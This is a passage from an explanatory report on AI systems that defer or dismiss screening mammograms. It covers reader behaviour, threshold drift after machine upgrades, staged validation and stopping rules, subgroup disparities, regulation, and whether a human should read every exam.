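| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's prediction | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Deferring prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra omissions. Clinicians had to acknowledge beforehand that a deferral meant the AI was giving no opinion, yet many seem to have taken it as a sign that the disease was absent. Omissions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

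The AI still showed its predictions for the other diseases, which may have drawn attention away from the one it deferred. A mammography system could have the same problem if it marked a suspicious spot in the left breast but made no prediction about a vague density in the right, though not if it deferred the whole exam. The experiment shows we can't safely assume that readers treat a deferral as if there were no AI.

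In *The message matters*, Patterson and Kunar (2024) had 152 non-experts look for tumours pasted into normal mammograms. Participants missed more tumours when every image came with a verdict, including "Cancer Absent", than when a message appeared only on suspicious images. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched the image before seeing the computer's marks. Vara's safety net appears only on suspicious exams, after the radiologist has searched the images, but its "normal" tag appears on unsuspicious exams and was visible before radiologists opened them.

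### Fatigue, practice and the case for harder worklists

The experiments above measured decisions over hours or, in the hospital study, months of ordinary work. None tracked radiologists who read only difficult exams for years, so the following points are conjecture.

Easy exams may give radiologists a rest. In PRAIM, exams without the "normal" tag took longer to read, so a session with the same number of exams but no easy ones would be longer and harder. If concentration drops towards the end, radiologists could lose some of the benefit of seeing cancers more often.

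Radiologists' skill could improve or decline. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 exams a year, 30 of them with cancer. If the AI removes 60% of the exams and the radiologist takes on no others, they still see about 30 cancers but roughly 3,000 fewer normal exams, and may become worse at recognising harmless variation. If the programme instead replaces the removed exams with deferred ones from elsewhere, the radiologist sees about 75 cancers a year, which could speed up learning. Trainees might need easy exams most, and Dratsch and colleagues' results suggest that they are also the readers most easily misled by AI.

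Defenders of deferral can argue that a harder worklist keeps readers alert and that the time saved lets them look more carefully. If dismissing the easy exams saved 40% of reading time, a programme could use a quarter of the saved time to give radiologists a sixth longer on each remaining exam. Eye tracking gives some support for directing radiologists' attention. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI found cancers more accurately while looking longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast. The researchers themselves raised the concern that this habit could make radiologists overlook a cancer the AI had not marked, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

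The Córdoba trial also fits the argument, but it cannot separate the effect of the harder worklist from that of the AI support. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested raising prevalence without AI, by adding fake targets to a simulated screening task. Participants found more targets, but in one experiment their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and they became no better at telling targets from normal images.

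### A study that would separate the effects

A programme with double reading could measure much of this while keeping at least one radiologist on every exam. One reader would read everything as usual. The other would be randomly assigned each month to read either the full worklist or only the exams the AI would defer. In months with the shorter list, the remaining exams would have a single reader, as low-risk exams did in MASAI.

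Researchers would then compare how the second group of readers handled deferred exams in the two kinds of month. They would measure the share of cancers each reader flagged, out of all those found at screening or diagnosed before the next visit, as well as false alarms and reading times through each session. In the months with the shorter list, they would also randomize whether the reader saw no message, a note that the AI had deferred, or the note and the AI's score. This would separate the effect of prevalence from that of the message.

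To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the miss rate from 30% to 20%, the study would need about 290 cancers, or roughly 50,000 women, in each group. Detecting a fall from 30% to 26%, the estimate above, would take about 2,000 cancers and 340,000 women per group. Differences between readers would increase the numbers needed. Inserting known cancers into the readers' caseload, as Evans and colleagues did, would give earlier results, but only a few could be added at a time because each one raises the prevalence that the study is trying to control.

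Monthly switching is too quick to reveal a change in skill. To detect one, some radiologists would have to stay on the shorter list for a year or more while colleagues continued to read everything. Both groups would then read the same ordinary mix of exams without AI, and the researchers would compare the results with those of a similar test taken before the study began.

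## What must be shown before a deferring system is deployed

A screening programme can learn much about a deferring AI before any woman's result depends on it. The evidence comes in stages, and each stage can reveal faults that earlier ones cannot.

| Stage | A failure it can catch | A failure it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Lock the model, thresholds and rules | A threshold picked because it gave the best test result | A model that does not suit the local machines |
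| Test on consecutive past exams | Scores that differ between machines | Changes since those images were taken |
| Run silently beside normal practice | Lost images and recent shifts in scores | Readers who behave differently once AI is in use |
| Run a prospective study with follow-up | A large rise in interval cancers | Faults that first appear after the study |
| Introduce the AI in steps, with a stopping rule | A sudden shift after launch | A slow rise in missed cancers at one site |

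Schiaffino and colleagues cite a similar sequence of phases from the World Health Organization, running from feasibility to durability. They argue that only AI tools in the last phase, when they are continuously monitored in use, deserve a strong recommendation.

### Locking the system and the tolerated loss

Locking the system means fixing its model version, image preparation and thresholds before anyone sees the test results. The programme also has to decide which exams the AI may not handle and how many missed cancers would count as failure.

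*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on GEMINI, a study in Aberdeen of a commercial program called Mia. The researchers specified in advance 17 ways of using the AI and named one as the main test, so they could compare many designs without promoting whichever one happened to do best.

The limit on missed cancers was less strict. De Vries's *Reporting Summary* states that the team planned for 65 cancers and a margin of 10%, so a workflow that found up to a tenth fewer cancers could have passed. At Aberdeen's detection rate, a loss of a tenth is nearly 100 cancers per 100,000 women. In PRAIM, radiologists found only about 10 cancers per 100,000 women screened among the exams that the AI had tagged normal. A system that dismissed such exams would therefore be very unlikely to fail a test with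 Aberdeen's margin.

### Past exams from the programme's own machines

The test set should consist of consecutive exams from every machine in use, with follow-up to the next screening visit. A sample chosen for convenience can lead to the wrong threshold. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems after calibrating them on only in situ or only invasive cancers. On a representative mix, their false positive rates ranged from 8.9% below the expected value to 41.8% above it.

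The Aberdeen team had learned the value of local testing before GEMINI, when they ran an older version of Mia on 55,916 exams from 2016 to 2019. The vendor had trained it on images from several manufacturers' machines, including Hologic's, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic machine model used in Aberdeen. At the vendor's preset threshold, the AI would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had recalled.

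The vendor then used some of the exams to set a local threshold, which exposed a second problem. At first, the AI would have recalled 8% to 13% of women each month, but this share jumped to between 24% and 39%, on a different date for each of four machines. Nobody had changed the AI, and the first human reader's recall rate had barely moved. The image files showed that each jump followed an upgrade of the mammography machine's software. The team finally used one threshold for images taken before the upgrade and another for images taken after it. The table compares results on the 45,444 exams that the vendor had not used for calibration.

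| Who decides | Threshold | Women recalled | Screen-detected cancers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, preset threshold | 0.11 | 48.3% | 98.3% |
| AI, one threshold per software version | 0.27 before upgrade, 0.43 after | 13.0% | 91.4% |
| First human reader | None | 5.4% | 86.1% |

### What a fixed threshold does when scores drift

Expressed as odds, the threshold doubled from 0.37 before the upgrade to 0.76 after it. A programme that had kept the old threshold would have treated many ordinary exams as suspicious.

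When an AI dismisses exams that score below a threshold, radiologists soon complain if its scores drift upward, because they get more exams to read. Downward drift is more dangerous because the AI dismisses more exams, including some with cancer, and the only immediate sign is a shorter worklist.

One upgrade can cause both problems. Aberdeen's fifth machine, a mobile unit, kept the old software throughout the study. If the service had applied the new threshold of 0.43 to every machine, the AI would probably have cleared too many of the women screened in the mobile unit.

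Low scores could cause an AI to miss cancers. In the Swiss study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial program on 22,673 exams. The median score was 10 out of 100 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE machines and 3 on Philips machines. With one threshold for all three, the program flagged 23.5% of the Siemens exams but 5.0% of the Philips ones. It missed 12 of the 33 cancers that screening had found on Philips machines, compared with 4 of the 82 found on the others.

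Separate thresholds helped only partly, because moving a threshold cannot correct a poor ranking. The AI still missed 8 of the 33 Philips cancers and 6 of the other 82, even though the team had chosen the thresholds on these same exams. Thirty-three cancers give only a rough estimate, but unfamiliarity is a plausible cause, since the vendor had trained the program mostly on images from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. If so, the AI gave unfamiliar images low scores, and a dismissal rule would have treated them as the safest cases.

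A simple precaution is to let the AI dismiss an exam only if the programme has tested that combination of machine model and software version. The image file normally records both, so this check doesn't depend on the AI recognising that an image is unfamiliar. Routine quality control can help find other differences. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) used images of a standard test object to look for differences in settings across UK machines.

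### Silent running beside normal practice

In silent running, the AI scores each new exam, but its output does not affect the woman's care. The 2026 UK evaluation of Google's AI, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, shows why good results on past exams are not enough.

On exams of 115,973 women from five screening services, the AI flagged 54.1% of the cancers diagnosed within 39 months, while the first human reader flagged 43.7%. The AI would have recalled 6.5% of women and the first reader 5.5%. The team then ran the AI silently at 12 London sites belonging to two of the services in the winter of 2023–24. After about two weeks, they found it was flagging far too many women and raised the thresholds.

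| Share of women flagged | AI, first period | First reader, first period | AI, after adjustment | First reader, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the AI to flag at most 2 percentage points more women than the first reader. Service 1 barely met this target, while service 2 was still 5.3 points above the reader. The original thresholds came from images about eight years old, and newer machines probably explain part of the shift. In the larger set of past exams, the AI would have recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one.

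The AUC for individual breasts was 0.98 in both the past exams and the silent run. The AI ranked cancers above healthy breasts about as well as before, but the threshold was in the wrong place. Monitoring only the AUC would not have revealed this problem.

Silent running also tests the computer systems around the AI. In GEMINI, an old coding error ended the radiographer's session after 30 minutes of inactivity, and the images of 4,992 women never reached the AI. Mia did not read another 1,260 exams because they fell outside its intended use. The evaluation included only 63% of the eligible women. A programme that plans its staffing around the AI needs this figure because people have to read the remaining exams.

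A short silent run provides little evidence about missed cancers. The London run included 73 cancers, counting only those that screening found. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues ran Mia silently in Birmingham for eight months, during which human readers' recalls led to 78 cancer diagnoses, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology annual scientific meeting* (2024). If a deferring AI had dismissed none of those 78, its true rate of dismissing such cancers could still be nearly 5%.

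### A prospective study that waits for interval cancers

The UK work also shows how much a simulation can differ from what readers do. When the evaluation team simulated replacing the second reader with Google's AI, cancer detection rose by 17.7%. In the London experiment by Warren and colleagues, where readers made new arbitration decisions, detection was 7.8 per 1,000 women with the same AI and 7.6 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance.

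In GEMINI, the AI affected care only by flagging exams that double reading had cleared. It flagged 1,345, and after another look, readers recalled 55 of these women and found 11 cancers. The savings in work were simulated. In the main design, the AI also replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first that the woman did not need a recall. De Vries and colleagues estimate that this design would find 10.4% more cancers with up to 31% fewer human reads. They do not yet have the three years of follow-up needed to count interval cancers.

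A study of dismissal has to go further, because it must leave some exams unread. The programme would randomly assign women to the AI rule or to normal reading, and follow everyone through the cancer registry until after the next screening visit. Radiologists would then review the old images of women who turned out to have cancer, mixed with images of healthy women, without knowing which were which. The programme could first run a paired study like the one in Córdoba, and reject a bad rule before any exam went unread.

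Such a study is slow. If a UK programme recruited women throughout 2027 and followed each for 39 months, it would finish collecting outcomes in early 2031. The vendor will probably have replaced the model by then. The programme could keep the images and run each new version on them to count the known cancers it would dismiss. This check would be fast, but it could not show how radiologists would respond to the new version or how it would handle images from newer machines.

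GEMINI avoided one source of change by pausing hardware and software updates to its mammography machines. Although a study can pause updates for a few months, a screening programme cannot pause them indefinitely.

### Staged use and a stopping rule

A cautious launch would start at one site, on machines the programme has tested, with a threshold that dismisses fewer exams than the evidence seems to allow. One radiologist could keep reading the dismissed exams for the first few months.

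A stopping rule states in advance what the programme will measure, what result will trigger action and who must act. A site that screens 23,000 women a year handles about 440 exams a week. If it expects the AI to dismiss 57% of them, as in PRAIM, chance alone should rarely take the weekly share outside 50% to 64%. A change as large as Aberdeen's would usually show within a week, even if it affected only one of four machines. The limits may need to be wider, because the London team saw large week-to-week changes in the women who attended.

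The rule should also cover exams that the AI has already classified as normal. If a site held letters reporting normal results until each weekly check was complete, radiologists could read any doubtful exams before the letters went out. Where women already wait two weeks for results, this need not delay anyone's letter.

Random audits of dismissed exams are of limited use because they find so few cancers. If radiologists at the same site checked 5% of these exams, or about 650 a year, they would find about one detectable cancer every nine years at PRAIM's rate of 1.7 per 10,000 tagged exams. Checking exams just below the threshold would be better, since cancers should be more common there.

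Vara's monitoring system can return a site to full reading, but only if the site has enough radiologists. If the AI had been dismissing 57% of exams, radiologists would suddenly have 2.3 times as many to read. A programme that had cut its staff to match the reduced workload might have to delay screening or leave the faulty AI running.

### When abstention widens the gap between groups

Average results can improve while one group of women does worse. Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, showed that this can happen when a model abstains on its least confident cases. An invented example with 300 cancers shows how.

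| | Cancers in other breasts | Cancers in dense breasts | All cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides every exam | 170 of 200 correct (85%) | 45 of 100 correct (45%) | 215 of 300 correct (72%) |
| AI abstains when unsure | 142 of 150 correct (95%) | 24 of 60 correct (40%) | 166 of 210 correct (79%) |

Dense tissue can hide a cancer, making the image look like a normal dense breast, so the AI may clear it with high confidence. Abstaining removes the doubtful cases but leaves these confident errors. The AI makes fewer errors than before in both dense and non-dense breasts, because it decides fewer cases. But it still clears 36% of women with cancer in dense breasts, compared with 4% of women with cancer in non-dense breasts, and nobody checks those exams.

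Jones and colleagues found that abstention can work well for every group if the model is equally accurate across groups before it abstains. They left open whether it is fair to defer some groups more often than others. The Nijmegen rule deferred exams of dense breasts more often. That protects women with dense breasts from some of the model's confident errors, but it also sends more of their exams to radiologists, who find them difficult too.

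A programme should ask what share of each group's exams the AI dismisses, and what share of those dismissed exams come from people with cancer. At least five breakdowns by group seem necessary.

- Breast density is the obvious one, but the UK evaluation could measure it only on Hologic images.
- Age matters partly because younger women are more likely to be attending for the first time, with no older images for comparison. On first exams in the UK evaluation, the AI would have recalled 7.1% of women and the first reader 11.8%.
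- Ethnicity is often missing from the records. Aberdeen's screening centre does not routinely record it, and the UK evaluation had only 21 cancers among women of mixed ethnicity.
- Equipment should mean the machine model and software version. A breakdown by manufacturer would have hidden the difference between the two Hologic models.
- Cancers that show only as calcifications need their own count, because image preparation can erase fine detail.

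These breakdowns take a lot of data. The UK evaluation team estimates that each group needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers to measure sensitivity to within 5 percentage points. They say this requires 10,000 to 15,000 exams, but at the detection rate in their own data it would require about 20,000 to 26,000. In the study by Warren and colleagues, 25 of 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers, so finding "no significant difference" in those subgroups is weak reassurance.

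The choice of women to include in an evaluation can also hide a gap. The UK evaluation counted a woman as healthy only if she had a later negative screening exam, which the researchers acknowledge may have excluded women who struggle to attend regularly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not require diverse datasets for validation, according to Derek Nguyen, a researcher quoted in Health Imaging's *Age, race and density status influence AI performance on mammogram reads*.

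### What regulators and guidelines allow

According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* (2026), Vara holds the first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms without a radiologist reading them. The certificate places the product in class IIb under the EU's Medical Device Regulation and does not cover women with symptoms. National guidelines still determine whether a screening programme may use the product, and some of Vara's customers work under guidelines that forbid it.

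The EU's AI Act will add further duties, including human oversight, for AI in regulated medical devices, which it treats as high-risk. The EU has postponed these duties until 2 August 2028. Vara presents its monitoring system as the oversight the Act will require. This is debatable, because the system tracks a site's overall figures and no person looks at the individual exam.

In the United States, the FDA separates software that marks or rates suspicious findings from triage software, which moves suspicious exams up the worklist. Under the FDA's definition, triage software does not remove exams from the reading queue, so AI that dismisses exams would not fit that category. There is a precedent in eye care, where the FDA in 2018 authorised IDx-DR to check images of the retina for diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting them. The mammography clearance described in Imaging Technology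 News' *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk* (2026) is for predicting a woman's future risk, not for dismissing her exam.

The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test them and what results the changes must achieve. They can then make those changes without a new application each time. The UK evaluation team wants similar regulatory frameworks for screening AI. A plan that covered threshold changes could have helped in Aberdeen, where the vendor recommended recalibrating Mia before GEMINI but time and governance constraints prevented it. The GEMINI team used Mia's old thresholds, and the AI flagged 14.6% of exams, compared with 13.0% in the earlier study.

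The NHS breast screening programme requires two human readers, according to the UK evaluation published in March 2026. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises the government, had earlier judged the evidence insufficient for routine use of AI, partly because little was known about interval cancers and preset thresholds. ICT&health's *AI matches radiologists in breast cancer screening study* (2026) describes the forthcoming EDITH trial, which will compare different AI tools at 30 sites. Schiaffino and colleagues, writing for Europe's breast radiologists a year before Vara received its certificate, thought AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers but did not recommend replacing both.

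### Whether every exam needs a human reader

The first argument for dismissal is staffing. ICT&health puts the UK's shortage of clinical radiologists at 29%, rising to 39% by 2029. Deborah Cunningham, a radiologist who worked on the UK evaluation, says that time saved on reading would free colleagues for tasks such as biopsies. A second argument is that a tired radiologist who spends a few seconds on an exam already tagged normal may provide little protection.

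Defenders of a human reader can reply that programmes can cut a lot of reading work while a person still reads every exam. In GEMINI's simulations, one such design cut human reads by 37% and missed none of the cancers that double reading had found. MASAI cut readings by 44%, but the reduction would have been about 81% if its AI had dismissed every exam with a score of 1 to 7, with no human reading. In the interim results, radiologists had found 2 cancers per 10,000 of those exams.

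A stronger reason to keep one reader, at least at first, is to check the AI. As long as someone reads the low-scoring exams, the programme learns within weeks about cancers the AI would have dismissed, instead of waiting for them to appear as interval cancers. A faulty threshold also affects every exam from a machine at once, whereas a careless radiologist affects only one worklist and usually has a second reader.

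This check can be temporary or limited to some exams. A programme could have one reader read every exam until its follow-up was complete, then stop reading the lowest-scoring exams from well-tested machines. It could bring the reader back for a few months after each new model or machine upgrade.

Liability is harder to settle when no radiologist reads the exam. A woman whose cancer was missed by a radiologist knows whose judgement to challenge. If the AI dismissed her exam, the fault could lie with the manufacturer, the clinic that upgraded its machine or the programme that chose the threshold. Blum and colleagues write that recalling women directly on an AI's output, without radiologists, would not be ethically or legally permissible in practice. They were discussing recalls, but a wrong dismissal is harder to discover than a wrong recall and can do more harm.

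A programme that accepts a threshold knows that the AI will dismiss some women with cancer, just as radiologists miss some now. Even with a clear rule about who pays, a missed cancer may not mean that the product was defective or that anyone was negligent if the AI stayed within the agreed limit. Before launch, the programme should decide who will review such cases, who will tell the woman that no person read her exam, and who will compensate her if the system failed.
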